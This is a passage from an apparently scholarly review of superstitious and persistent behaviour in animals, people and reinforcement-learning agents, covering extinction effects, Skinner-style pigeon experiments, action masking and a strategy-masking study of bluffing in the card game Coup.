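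When the switch appeared in at most one in 232 decisions, the models did not learn to make it in any of the 90 runs. Training strengthened the old action, removing between a quarter and a half of the small probability that the models had given the hammer. GRPO provides no learning signal from a group in which every attempt fails, so a model that kept turning the key in a changed lock was not corrected, but it was still rewarded for succeeding with the key in normal games.

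The ideal belief after two failures was still 57 percent in these games, so the models persisted for too long. But they weren't superstitious, because the key really had caused its rewards. They had copied a bad habit from their training games. Failures with the key weren't enough to correct it, because this method also required successes with the hammer. A tester using a method like GRPO should therefore count successes with the alternative as well as unrewarded tries of the old action.

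In 138 of the 210 runs, the agent learned to switch tools for none of the nine tested rules. In 53 it learned to switch for all nine, and in only 19 for some of them. In one run, the probability of switching for a rule rose by 93 percentage points even though the agent had never tried the alternative tool on that rule. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure.

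Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would learn to switch, using an estimate made before training. For each problem, they estimated the chance q that a single attempt would switch in time and win. In a group of N attempts, the chance of at least one such win is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. Summing this over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups. Runs with about 35 expected successful groups had an even chance of learning to switch. The chance was one in ten with about 10 expected successful groups and nine in ten with about 80.

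The number of groups matters more than the number of attempts, because a second win in the same group adds little. With 102,400 attempts divided into groups of 4 or 16, nine of ten runs learned to switch, but only one of ten did with groups of 256. All ten runs with groups of 256 learned to switch when they went through the same 400 problems eight times instead of once.

At one in 232 decisions, no run had learned to switch within the original training budget. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs did, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. A tester who stopped at the original budget would have concluded that the preference for the key was permanent.

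The count outperformed simpler ones across 910 runs that tested twelve changes to the training method, although the number of successful groups a run needed varied. The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle world, and none of these models had more than 85 million parameters. The researchers also tested OLMo-3-7B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, on single decisions. After one failure, it switched 95 percent of the time when its expectation about the usual tool was weak and 74 percent when it was strong. It couldn't play whole games reliably enough for the researchers to repeat the reinforcement learning experiment.

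### Why occasional rewards make behaviour last

Animals also usually persist for longer after food stops if it had followed an action or signal on only some trials rather than on every trial. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. According to *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* (Gallistel, 2025), animals rewarded on one trial in ten take ten times as many unrewarded trials to stop responding as animals rewarded on every trial.

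Children can show the effect too. In *Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children*, children rewarded every time followed a learned rule in 75 percent of responses during training and 51 percent after rewards stopped. For children rewarded only some of the time, the rate fell from 66 to 59 percent.

Ordinary value learning predicts that an agent rewarded on every try will persist longer after the rewards stop than one rewarded only occasionally. An agent that receives a reward of 1 on every try learns a value of 1.0 for the action, while one rewarded on a tenth of its tries learns a value of about 0.1. If each failure removes a tenth of the remaining value, the first agent needs 29 failures to fall below 0.05 and the second needs only seven. Gallistel argues that models of this kind can't explain why animals show the opposite pattern, because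 in these models every unrewarded trial weakens what the animal has learned.

Inference can easily explain why animals that were rewarded less often keep responding for longer after rewards stop. An animal that has always found food after a signal should notice quickly when the food stops, while one that found it a tenth of the time has already had many trials without food. In Gallistel's model, the animal keeps a record of past events and, for each point at which a change might have occurred, compares its estimates of how often reward came before and after that point. It concludes that something has changed when the evidence is strong enough. With the threshold set at odds of 100 to 1 in favor of a change, the model reproduced the pattern seen in pigeons pecking a lit key, for reward probabilities from 0.1 to 0.75.

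*Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* derives a further prediction from the idea that partial reward makes training and extinction hard to tell apart. If an animal treats both as the same situation, its old response should be less likely to return after a rest. This prediction is a useful test of the inference account because it concerns behavior after responding has stopped.

The effect matters for superstition because accidental rewards usually follow only some instances of an action. Suppose a pigeon hops 20 times between feedings, so that food follows one hop in 20. By Gallistel's scaling, it would take 20 times as many unrewarded hops to stop as a bird fed after every hop. If the bird fed after every hop stopped after 50, this one would stop after about 1,000. Skinner's pigeon made more than 10,000, but at least some of that persistence could be a normal response to infrequent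 food. However, the scaling comes from pecks in separate trials, so applying it to continuous hopping is a guess.

### Rival explanations of the effect

The match between animals' behaviour and the inference account doesn't show that animals infer anything. The psychologist Abram Amsel proposed an emotional explanation, which *How to Improve Behavioral Parent and Teacher Training for Children with ADHD* summarises. An animal that expects a reward and doesn't get it becomes frustrated, and it soon learns to expect the frustration. If it is rewarded only some of the time, it learns to keep responding anyway. An animal rewarded every time never learns this, so it gives up sooner when the rewards stop. Green, Leibenluft and colleagues (2026), in *Frustrative nonreward*, report that an anti-anxiety drug and damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, can each remove this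 difference in persistence. This fits Amsel's theory well, although animals might also carry out a sensible strategy through emotion.

A simpler explanation relies on memory of the previous trial. As *Avian Emotions* explains, a partially rewarded animal learns to respond shortly after both rewarded and unrewarded trials. A continuously rewarded animal learns to respond only after rewarded ones, so extinction is a bigger change for it. This explanation works best when trials follow each other closely, but birds have also shown the effect with widely spaced trials. If similarity to past experience were the whole explanation, unrewarded trials before training should also make a partial schedule easier to learn. *Mechanisms of the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect* reports that they made no difference.

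Researchers also disagree about whether animals track rewards per trial or rewards per minute. Partial reward normally reduces both. Bouton, Woods and Todd, in *Separation of time-based and trial-based accounts of the partial reinforcement extinction effect*, equated the expected time to a reward and still found the effect in rats. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb gave rats either one or two food pellets per trial and found that this difference in reward rate had no reliable effect on extinction. These results favour the per-trial account. But in *Mechanisms of the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, partially rewarded animals still persisted for longer when rewards continued at a much lower rate instead of stopping, and the paper concludes that animals learn about both.

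The partial-reinforcement extinction effect doesn't always appear. *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory* reports none in a common strain of laboratory mice. An experiment in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* that controlled the reward rate also found no effect in mice, though the evidence for no difference was only about twice as strong as the evidence for one. Results with people are mixed as well. *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013) describes tree planters who worked less productively under partial reward, even when it paid more on average. It also outlines behavioural momentum theory, which holds that rarer rewards weaken a preference overall but make extinction less noticeable, so the result depends on which influence is stronger.

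### Can some prior excuse any persistence?

One objection to the Bayesian standard is that it can justify any amount of persistence. If a learner persists through a thousand failures, a theorist can suppose that it began with a very strong belief that the world doesn't change. Courville, Daw and Touretzky (2006), in *Bayesian theories of conditioning in a changing world*, point out that animals with different assumptions about change will draw different conclusions from the same experience. Gallistel (2012), in *Extinction from a rationalist perspective*, allows that behaviour may also look far from optimal because the experiment doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the animal's strategy evolved. Both points are reasonable, but someone who makes them only after seeing the results can't be proved wrong.

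By this calculation, a player with one try left is right to keep using the key after ten failures only if fewer than about one lock in 12 million changes. Few people would defend that assumption. Persistence is easier to excuse if the action rarely worked in the first place. If the key had opened only one chest in a hundred, a player who initially saw a 5 percent chance of a change would need 293 failures to think a change more likely than not. Anyone who excuses persistence should therefore state both how often the world changes and how often the action used to work.

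A tester can prevent the argument by fixing both numbers in advance, as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did when they wrote the games. Before the reinforcement learning, they also checked that the models had learned those numbers, because a learner may not pick up the prior that its environment implies, as the flatter responses to rarely seen rules show. In their experiment with rare switches, the models copied the games they had seen but still persisted for too long in the environment they played in. The tester therefore has to state whether persistence is judged against that environment or against the demonstrations.

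Researchers cannot set the priors of animals and people, but they can instead state their assumptions before the test. Gallistel's model has one adjustable number, the strength of evidence needed to conclude that a change has happened. Once a researcher has estimated this number from one set of extinction data, it is fixed.

How long a learner can reasonably keep up the superstitious panel tap depends partly on how often reward followed taps in the training log. Suppose reward followed 60 percent of taps, none of which caused it, and the tester then withholds all rewards. A learner that can't tell coincidence from cause may reasonably expect 60 percent of taps to be rewarded, so each unrewarded tap raises the odds that rewards have stopped by a factor of 2.5. If the learner initially saw a 5 percent chance that rewards had stopped, four unrewarded taps would make that more likely than not.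 If it started at 0.1 percent, it would need eight. Even then, it should put the odds above 9 to 1 after ten unrewarded taps, so a preference for tapping that was still at full strength after a hundred would be very hard to justify.

The calculation assumes that a change is permanent. Gallistel (2025) notes that extinguished behaviour often returns after a delay, and interprets this as a bet that the old conditions may have come back. If changes sometimes reverse, an occasional tap long after the rewards stopped can be sensible too, so the tester should also state in advance the chance of a reversal.

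## What removal and extinction tests found in animals and people

Whether Skinner's hopping pigeon was superstitious depends on why it hopped. Later experiments suggest that delivering food on a timer produces certain movements in pigeons, whatever they were doing when the food arrived.

### Skinner's extinction count

Skinner stood his pigeon on a large drum that closed an electric contact at each step, and he counted more than 10,000 hops. The bird had been getting food once a minute, and he treated the hop as extinguished when it made few or no hops in 10 or 15 minutes. His only graph shows the hop coming back after he restarted the feeding clock. The paper doesn't show how long the 10,000 hops took, or whether the bird slowed down steadily or in bursts.

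The hop also developed gradually from a different movement. The bird first turned its head sharply to the left, then began turning its whole body, and after many hours was hopping from its right foot to its left. Skinner's account allows for such drift, but because of it the count applies only to the hop, and Skinner doesn't say how many feedings had followed the hop.

### Pecking where Skinner saw rituals

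Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and kept much better records. Whatever they did, four pigeons got two seconds of access to grain, every 12 seconds in one condition and every 8 seconds on average in another. Two other birds got grain only if they pecked a lit key at least 12 seconds after the last delivery, and two of the first four later switched to this arrangement. Simmelhag sorted the birds' behaviour into 16 categories and pressed a button for each one she saw, which gave the probability of each category in every second after a feeding.

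Soon after eating, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings or sidestepped along the wall. These interim activities differed from bird to bird. Later in the interval, each bird changed to what the paper calls its terminal response and usually kept it up until the food came. All four birds that got free food ended up with the same one, pecking at the wall that held the food opening.

How the pecking began is a serious problem for Skinner's explanation. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds kept their heads in the food opening more than they did anything else, so food followed this behaviour more often than any other. On Skinner's account the behaviour should have grown stronger, but it disappeared abruptly and pecking took its place. One bird didn't peck at all in its first seven sessions, then made pecking its main response in the eighth. Once a bird had started to peck,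 its terminal response didn't change again over a further 45 to 140 sessions.

When the birds had to earn their food, they went through similar sequences of movements and pecked no faster than when it was free. Staddon and Simmelhag suggest that the requirement mainly determines where a pigeon pecks. This comparison is weaker evidence against Skinner, because he could reply that accidental rewards work as well as earned ones.

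The birds' behaviour also followed the chance of food quite closely. In the variable condition, no gap between feedings lasted between 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird that had waited more than 13 seconds would get no food until the 21st second. At about this point, one bird pecked less and briefly went back to turning in circles.

Pigeons peck at food, so the simplest explanation is that they learn when food is due and start pecking in advance, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal. Staddon and Simmelhag think this explains most of their results but not all. One bird kept its head in the food opening as its terminal response for more than 26 sessions before it switched to pecking, and other laboratories had seen different movements last a long time. They also suspect that Skinner sometimes described interim activities, which can be more striking than the terminal response. The hop wasn't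 an interim activity, because it became more frequent as the next feeding approached.

### One shared pattern

In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) fed four pigeons every 15 seconds in 20 daily sessions. A shared pattern appeared within the first two sessions. The birds typically circled away after eating, then returned to the wall beside the food hopper, where they stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads, swung their necks and bumped the wall with their breasts. One bird often stood almost still near the wall instead. The study found neither individual rituals nor pecking at first. Movements that Skinner had seen as different birds' rituals, such as the pendulum swing, were parts of this shared pattern.

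Four further experiments, each with four birds, tested whether rewards controlled this behaviour:

| Change | Prediction if accidental rewards are responsible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two birds learn to peck the wall for food and two learn to turn, then the food comes free | The trained movement continues | It declined rapidly, and the usual pattern replaced it |
| No food for 12 sessions, then free food again | New movements appear | The usual pattern returned in all four birds |
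| Food comes as soon as the bird has stayed by the hopper for three seconds | The pattern takes up much more of the time | It took up slightly less in three birds and slightly more in one |
| Food comes only if the bird has kept away from the hopper | The pattern doesn't develop | All four birds developed it, and one kept it up while it declined in the others |

The second result in the table differs from Skinner's. His bird picked up a walking pattern after its second extinction, though Timberlake and Lucas suggest that it may have moved to another form of the same pattern. Their observers agreed on more than 90 percent of classifications. In the experiment with trained pecking and turning, the observer didn't know which birds had learned which movement.

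Rewards had some influence. The birds that had learned to turn kept moving around more than the others, and the rule against staying near the hopper reduced the pattern in three birds. But the behaviors that replaced it, such as circling or standing a little way off, were also ones that pigeons had shown when food was free.

Timberlake and Lucas saw some pecking in particular strains of pigeon and after extended training. When they put the hopper in the middle of the floor of a large chamber, the birds circled it as if searching the ground for food. Timberlake and Lucas conclude that frequent feeding brings out parts of a pigeon's natural foraging behaviour, and that the surroundings help determine which parts. Research on other birds supports this. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that ring-necked doves behaved much like pigeons when given free food, while chickens almost exclusively scratched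 and pecked at the floor, as their wild relatives do when foraging.

The hopping could therefore have been foraging behaviour that continued after the food stopped. A control group that never got food just after a hop would help settle this.

### When the first few rewards are real

An experimenter can also choose the action, by rewarding it a few times and then giving rewards regardless of behavior. In *Superstitious key pecking after three peck-produced reinforcements*, Neuringer (1970) gave untrained pigeons grain for their first three pecks at a key. For about 50 sessions after that, the birds received grain on several different schedules whatever they did, and they kept pecking. FORRT's database of replications lists one successful repeat of the study, by Gleeson and colleagues in 1989.

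Outdated learning from three rewards seems too weak to explain why the birds kept pecking for 50 sessions. With a learning rate of 0.1, three rewards of 1 would raise the value of pecking from zero to 0.27, and 17 unrewarded pecks would bring it back below 0.05. Something else must have sustained the pecking, and accidental pairings of pecks with grain are an obvious candidate.

The key itself is another possible cause of the pecking. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes an experiment in which Brown and Jenkins lit a key and then delivered grain, without requiring a peck. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key within 160 trials, most for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Control birds, for which the light didn't come before the food, did not peck reliably. Other researchers found that pigeons kept pecking even when a peck turned off the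 light and cancelled the food, which is hard to explain as an effect of reward.

Ingvarsson and Fernandez apply this objection to several studies of pecking under free food, including Neuringer's, because those studies used coloured lights that may have prompted the pecks. They report that pecking often fell under free food, sometimes almost to zero. If accidental pairings were enough to maintain pecking, it should have continued in most of these studies. They conclude that free rewards seldom maintain a previously rewarded response, and that when they do, the effect is brief.

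The two birds that Timberlake and Lucas trained to peck also stopped. Timberlake and Lucas suggest that longer training could make pecking more dominant, and that a lit key may be a more attractive target than a bare wall. They add that earlier researchers, who relied on automatic counts, might have seen plenty of wall-directed movement alongside the pecks if they had watched the birds.

Pecking is a poor action for a superstition test with pigeons, since food makes them peck anyway. Turning is only slightly better, because pigeons also circle after eating. A better design would use an action that free food doesn't prompt and would include a group that gets the same free food without first being rewarded for the action.

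### Lost opportunity and unlearning

In all of these experiments, the birds could still perform the action. An experimenter can instead remove a rat's lever and return it later. The rat can't press while the lever is gone, so the pause doesn't show whether it has unlearned anything. How much it presses once the lever is back is a better sign.

In latent extinction, the animal learns that the reward is gone without making the response that used to produce it. For example, the experimenter might remove the lever but let the rat visit the food cup and find it empty. Suppose the rat values a visit to the cup at 1.0 and pressing the lever, which leads to the cup, at 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, finding the cup empty 18 times lowers the value of a visit to 0.15.

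A model-free learner would still value pressing at 0.9, because it updates that value only when it presses. A learner with a model of the task would combine what it knows about the lever with what it has just learned about the cup, and value pressing at 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.14. The two would differ on the first press after the lever came back. Later presses are less useful for telling them apart, because the model-free learner also learns from each one that the cup is no longer worth visiting.

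A control group should spend the same amount of time with neither the lever nor access to the cup. If both groups press less when the lever returns, the cause may be forgetting or a change in the surroundings. If only the group that visited the empty cup presses less, those visits probably caused the drop.

Resurgence is the return of an old response when a newer one stops working. The experimenter rewards response A, then rewards B instead of A, and finally stops rewarding both. If the learner goes back to A in the last phase, the loss of reward in the second phase can't have erased A. The experimenter can include a third response that never earns a reward, like the control card described earlier, to check whether the learner is simply trying everything. A learner that moves from a removed action to a look-alike could likewise return to the original when the look-alike fails and the original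 is available again, so its switch to the look-alike wouldn't be evidence that it had unlearned the original.

### Devaluation, degradation and habit

Outcome devaluation tests whether a learner acts because of what the action brings. The usual steps are:

1. Train a rat to press a lever for food pellets and to pull a chain for sugar water.
2. Without the lever and the chain, make one reward less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat pellets until it is full.
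3. Bring back the lever and the chain, deliver no rewards, and count the first responses on each.

If the rat now presses less but still pulls the chain, its pressing depends on how much it wants pellets. If it presses as much as before, psychologists call the pressing a habit. The test must give no rewards, because a rat that pressed and got an unwanted pellet could learn from that. Chain pulling controls for a general loss of appetite or energy. Feeding one group pellets and another group sugar water ensures that the result doesn't depend on which action the rats prefer.

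Contingency degradation leaves the reward as attractive as before but changes how much the action raises the chance of getting it (ΔP). Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 5 percent of the seconds in which it presses and never otherwise, so ΔP is 0.05. The experimenter then adds free pellets in 5 percent of the seconds without a press. Food still follows presses as often as it did, but ΔP is now zero. If the rat presses less, it is responding to more than the pairing of presses with food. It may also press less because it is fuller or spends more time at the food cup, so a second action that earns a different food is a useful control here too.

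To reduce unwanted behaviour in people, practitioners deliver the reward it used to earn, such as attention, on a timer. Ingvarsson and Fernandez argue that the behaviour may decline partly because these free rewards prompt other activities that compete with it. A decline therefore does not prove that the person has noticed that the reward no longer depends on the behaviour.

Contingency degradation can't be used on a superstitious action, because ΔP is already zero. Devaluation can, but it wouldn't settle the dispute over the pigeons, because the accidental-reward and foraging explanations both predict that a well-fed bird would stop hopping.

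De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in people by overtraining them, and failed each time. This doesn't mean that people have no habits, but a tester can't assume that long training has turned a person's preference into a habit, which would survive the loss of its reward. The preference may still depend on what the person expects to gain.

### People who get rewards for nothing

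Behaviorist Book Club's *Superstitious behavior in humans* reproduces the abstract of an experiment Ono published in 1987. Twenty undergraduates sat in a booth with three large levers, and nobody told them to do anything in particular. A counter added a point every 30 or 60 seconds, either exactly or on average, as a red lamp lit and a buzzer sounded briefly. Three coloured signals also appeared, unrelated to the points or to what the students did.

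Three of the 20 people developed persistent superstitious behaviour. One made a few short pulls on a lever followed by long ones, and another touched many things in the booth. The third showed biased responding that Ono calls sensory superstition. Most of the others showed nothing consistent. With such a small sample, the true rate could be from about 3 to 38 percent. The behaviour lasted while the free points kept coming, which is a weaker standard of persistence than continuing after the points stop.

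Ingvarsson and Fernandez point out that people in such experiments may invent a rule about how the points work and then follow it, so the rule could cause the behaviour instead of the rewards. They describe a study by Aeschleman and colleagues in which some participants tried to keep the word "good" on a screen and others tried to stop the word "bad" from appearing. Participants' actions had no effect on the words, which appeared every 6 seconds or every 6 minutes in one experiment, and every 15 seconds or never in another.

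The people who rarely or never saw "bad" were the most confident that they had found a way to control the screen. This measures belief, not behaviour, but it suggests a kind of superstition that extinction would miss, because a person who acts to prevent something sees each quiet minute as a success. Evidence against the belief would come from stopping the action and finding that nothing bad happens.

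Lu, Teng and Zhang (2024), in *The Development of Superstitions in Uncontrollable Environment*, let people explore a much larger set of actions. Their 281 participants played 100 rounds of a game in which they typed sequences using four keys to look for gems. Success was random, with an average chance of 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent depending on the group. About half predicted their chance of success in each round and rated their control over the results every ten rounds. The others gave ratings only at the end.

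People felt more in control when rewards were more frequent, although this levelled off above a 50 percent reward rate. The variety of sequences they tried was greatest in the 10 percent group and fell as the reward rate rose. In most groups people were clearly more likely to repeat a sequence after a win than after a loss, but in the 90 percent group the difference was only 4 percentage points and could have been due to chance. In the groups with more frequent rewards, people settled on a small set of familiar sequences and expected new ones to do worse.

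This makes such beliefs hard to correct. Any sequence in the 90 percent group succeeded nine times in ten, so people who stuck to a favourite saw it work well and had little chance to find out that the others worked equally well. The same thing can happen to an agent with ε set to zero. Lu and colleagues also found that a higher rating of control predicted higher expectations of reward over the next ten rounds, and vice versa. This could be a feedback loop, though the evidence is correlational. The game didn't take away a key or stop the rewards, so the results show how a feeling of control develops but not how long it would last after such a change.

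### Monkeys and random rewards

In *Superstitious learning of abstract order from random reinforcement*, Jin, Jensen and colleagues (2022) looked for a more complex kind of superstition. Three rhesus monkeys saw two pictures at a time on a touchscreen and chose one. One set of five pictures had a hidden order, and choosing the higher-ranked picture always earned a reward. Another set of five had no order, and rewards were random. The monkeys first saw four pairs from each set, then all ten, six of them new.

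The random rewards came in two versions, and each monkey did 20 sessions of each, with new pictures every session. In the neutral version, the chance of a reward matched the monkey's recent success with the ordered pictures. In the discouraging version, pictures the monkey chose often were less likely to bring a reward. The chance was 1 − 0.7ⁿ⁺¹, where n is the number of times the monkey had passed over the picture since last choosing it. A picture the monkey had just chosen had a 30 percent chance of a reward, and one it had passed over four times had an 83 percent chance.

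The researchers estimated how strongly each monkey ranked the unordered pictures, and whether the ranking from training predicted choices in the test. They compared the monkeys with random choices and with a Q-learning program that they had fitted to the monkeys' behaviour:

| | Monkeys | Q-learning | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of ranking, neutral rewards | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
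| Strength of ranking, discouraging rewards | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Transfer to the test, neutral rewards | 0.41 | 0.22 | About 0 |
| Transfer to the test, discouraging rewards | 0.10 | About 0 | About 0 |

With neutral rewards, ordinary value learning produces an equally strong ranking from chance wins. With discouraging rewards it doesn't, but the monkeys still had preferences, and two of the three kept them from training to the test. Jin and colleagues conclude that the monkeys imposed an order on random events. All three had a month to several years of experience with ordered sets, and may have inferred, reasonably but wrongly, that every set had an order.

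The monkeys may also have simply been repeating their earlier choices. With the unordered pictures, they were as likely to repeat a choice after a loss as after a win, which is what a choice kernel predicts. A monkey that repeats its choices would also tend to favour, in new pairs, the pictures it had often chosen in training. The Q-learning program had a term for favouring the left or right side but none for repeating choices, so its failure doesn't rule out repetition. The monkeys may also have liked some pictures from the start, and the researchers acknowledge that their explanations don't predict which order a monkey will adopt.

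The penalty for having favourites was also fairly mild. If n counts only the times a picture appeared, a monkey choosing at random would earn a reward about 46 percent of the time. A monkey that always followed a fixed order would earn one about 38 percent of the time with all ten pairs in use. The monkeys actually earned one 46 percent of the time, so their preferences can't have lowered their reward rate much compared with random choice.

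If past rewards made no difference to the monkeys' choices, their preferences weren't superstitions in the sense used here. The test with new pairs is still a useful model for a look-alike test because it measures whether a preference carries over to choices the animal has never faced. A removal test could add a phase in which the favourite picture disappears and all rewards stop.

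## What removal tests found in game-playing and simulated agents

Simulated agents allow interventions that would be difficult with a pigeon or a monkey. A tester can keep an agent's weights frozen and lift a mask, bring back a stored value the agent never used, or put the agent somewhere it wouldn't have gone by itself. Several experiments since 2019 have done one of these things, but none removed a useless action and compared a look-alike with a matched control. Researchers described only one agent's behaviour as superstitious, and they didn't test that agent with an intervention.

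### A ritual in an investment game

In *Superstition in the Network*, five agents with different random seeds learned to play Invest, a small video game about lending money. The agent collects a few coins and lends them by walking into one of three bankers. The banker disappears with the coins, and after a delay the agent gets back more than it lent, wherever it is standing:

| Banker | Takes | Pays back | Delay | Profit per tick of game time |
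|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 ticks | 0.07 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 ticks | 0.13 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 ticks | 0.06 |

All five agents ended up lending only to the green banker. After each loan they ran to a far corner on the right of the board, waited for the banker to come back, then ran to him and lent again. Some agents always used the top corner and others the bottom one. Waiting next to the banker would have earned more, because they could have lent again sooner.

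The researchers assume that each agent happened to wander into its corner after lending and was there when the money arrived. Because the agent gets the payout whether or not it goes there, it has little reason to drop the habit. The researchers compare this with Skinner's pigeons.

They also noticed that the walk takes about as long as the green banker's delay, which suggests it might work as a clock. If the agent stood still, the screen would probably barely change from one tick to the next, with little to indicate when the money was due. During a walk, each position goes with a different waiting time. The learning method used only five steps of experience at a time, so credit for a payout 30 ticks later had to pass back through the estimated values of the screens in between. A walk would make those screens easier to tell apart, so it may have helped the agent learn that lending brought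 the payout, even though the walk itself didn't.

The agents' training history fits this idea. An agent loses points as soon as it lends, and the agents first stopped lending to the blue banker, then the red and finally the green. They resumed lending to the green banker only once they had a way to predict his payout. Their average score of 69.6 beat five of the six planning programs in the comparison, though the best program scored 190.

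The walk to the corner may well be superstitious, but the evidence comes only from scores and videos of play. The researchers don't report how often the agents visited the corners before their first payout, so the agents may have had a built-in tendency to drift right. They also don't report where each agent was standing when its early payouts arrived, which would be the most direct check on their explanation.

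A tester could change the green banker's delay and retrain the agents to see whether they then wait at a different distance. The tester could also wall off an agent's favourite corner in a frozen copy and see whether the agent prefers the opposite corner, as the analogue, to a control spot that looks different but takes equally long to reach. If it did, its choice would depend on resemblance to the blocked corner and not just on the length of the walk.

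### Lifting a mask

Experiments with action masks can run a removal test in reverse, by hiding actions during training and making them available afterwards. Huang and Ontañón did this with agents that harvest resources in μRTS, a simplified strategy game. At each step, the agent picked the map square holding the unit it would command. Usually only two squares held a unit it could use, and a mask hid the rest. Games lasted at most 200 steps, and the agent earned one point for harvesting each resource and another for bringing it back to base.

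With the mask, the agents scored an average of 40 on every map. The researchers then tested them without it:

| Map size | Score without the mask | Invalid squares chosen per game | Share of 200 steps | Share if choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 33.5 | 81 | 41% | 88% |
| 10 × 10 | 25.9 | 137 | 68% | 98% |
| 16 × 16 | 17.3 | 166 | 83% | 99% |
| 24 × 24 | 17.4 | 151 | 76% | 99.7% |

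The figures are averages over four seeds. Some games may have ended early because the agent had harvested everything, so the true share of invalid choices could be higher than the value in the fourth column, especially on the small maps.

The agents had learned something about which squares to choose. On the largest map they picked a valid square about one time in four, while a random choice would be valid about one time in 290. A mask blocks direct learning about the actions it hides, so this skill probably came from raising the scores of squares that held a usable unit. The agents still wasted most of their turns on the three larger maps.

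Most of these errors probably reflect a lack of training on the restored actions. The mask had prevented the agents from choosing invalid squares, so they could never have been rewarded for doing so. But an empty square may have held a worker earlier in the game, when choosing it was useful. An agent that kept choosing that square after the worker left would be showing something closer to obsolete learning. The researchers counted the invalid choices but didn't record which squares they were, so we can't distinguish between the two explanations.

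The experiment lacked a useful control, an untrained network tested without the mask. It did include agents that trained without a mask and lost 0.01 points for each invalid choice. These agents made almost no invalid choices but scored 1 or less on the three larger maps, so a low rate of invalid choices can mean that an agent has learned to do very little.

In 2026, Zabounidis and colleagues saw a similar drop in performance when they removed the mask in Craftax, so the problem isn't limited to the older game.

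### A puzzle-game agent that chose only invalid moves

An agent can also perform well with an action mask while the preferences hidden by the mask get worse. Kristensen and Burelli (2020), in *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games*, trained agents on *Lily's Garden*, where players click groups of matching pieces. The board has up to 117 squares. If the agent clicks an invalid square, it loses 0.5 points and nothing else happens.

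One agent was trained with a strict mask that set the probability of invalid squares to exactly zero. Its rewards rose quickly, but training broke down after about 1.5 million steps. The network had put 100 percent of its probability on an invalid square, so when the mask removed that square, no square had a probability above zero.

The paper doesn't explain how the preference for the invalid square developed. The square may have been a good choice on other boards, and the network may have carried the preference over to boards where the square was invalid. The mask would have prevented the failed clicks that could have corrected the preference. This is roughly the reverse of valid-action suppression, in which the effects of an action's failures spread to states where the action is valid.

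Without the mask, this agent was worse than a random one at finding a valid square. But the researchers tested a copy saved after 6.5 million steps, long after the breakdown, so the result may be due more to failed training than to masking. A copy saved shortly before the breakdown would have been more informative. The test also can't identify a misplaced preference, because it doesn't show whether the agent favoured squares that had earned it rewards on other boards.

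Another agent received the list of valid squares as part of its input but could still click anywhere. It reached its best performance after 0.5 million steps, compared with 4 million for a similar agent without the list. It also chose valid squares and completed levels more often than any other agent in the study. Unlike the agent with the strict mask, it could learn from invalid clicks.

A third failure is closer to persistence. An agent that trained without a mask got stuck after 400,000 steps, clicking the same invalid square again and again. The clicks didn't change the board, so its training data filled with identical failures.

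The policy-gradient formula given earlier suggests why the penalties didn't correct this. An action becomes less likely when its reward is below the agent's average. If an agent chooses one action almost all the time, that action's reward is nearly equal to the average, however bad it is. The agent needs to try something better before the penalties can make the repeated action less likely. Restarting the level after 100 steps prevented the loop by giving the agent a fresh board.

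It is unclear whether an accidental reward started the habit, so this isn't good evidence of superstition. But it is another reason to count successes with other actions as well as failures of the preferred one.

### Bringing back a value the agent had ignored

Some agents keep separate values for different kinds of reward, so a tester can switch one off and on again. In *Strategy Masking*, Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) used this method to study lying in Coup, a card game in which players claim to hold cards they may not have. An opponent can challenge a claim, and whoever is wrong loses a card.

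The agent learned four values for each action, which predicted future rewards for winning, for catching a liar, for lying successfully and for tricking an opponent into a mistaken challenge. Winning earned 10 points and the other three earned 1 point each. The agent then chose the action with the highest total:

total(a) = m₁Q_win(a) + m₂Q_challenge(a) + m₃Q_lie(a) + m₄Q_bait(a)

The weights m₁ to m₄ form the strategy mask. During training, the weight for winning was 1 and the others were 0, so the agent chose its actions only to win. It still learned the other three values from its games.

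An invented example shows what happens when a tester changes the weight for lying after training:

| | Value for winning | Value for lying | Total, weight 0 | Total, weight 1 | Total, weight −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest move | 5.0 | 0.2 | **5.0** | 5.2 | **4.8** |
| Bluff | 4.8 | 0.9 | 4.8 | **5.7** | 3.9 |

The agent is honest at a weight of 0 and bluffs at a weight of 1, although its stored values are the same in both cases.

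Keane and colleagues varied the weight from −5 to 5 and ran 5,000 games at each setting. With a weight of 1, the agent lied up to 70 percent of the time, and it won less often as the weight increased. With negative weights it almost stopped lying and won nearly as often as before. (The agent also lied at a weight of 0 when it expected this to help it win, so the restored value isn't responsible for all of the lying.)

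In a separate comparison, the researchers recorded the agent's decisions in 5,000 games and worked out what it would have chosen in the same situations with a different weight. This is a good way to study a frozen agent because neither the opponents nor the course of the game can affect the comparison.

The agent's choices at a weight of 0 didn't show how strongly it would favour lying at a weight of 1, so a weight of 0 can hide a preference, as a mask or epsilon-greedy can.

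The stored value was neither superstitious nor obsolete, because a successful lie did cause the reward for lying and would still have earned it. But the value may have been inaccurate. The agent learned it while playing only to win, so its predictions were based on continuing to play that way. The researchers' proof that the values converge covers the weighted total but doesn't cover a value with a weight of 0.

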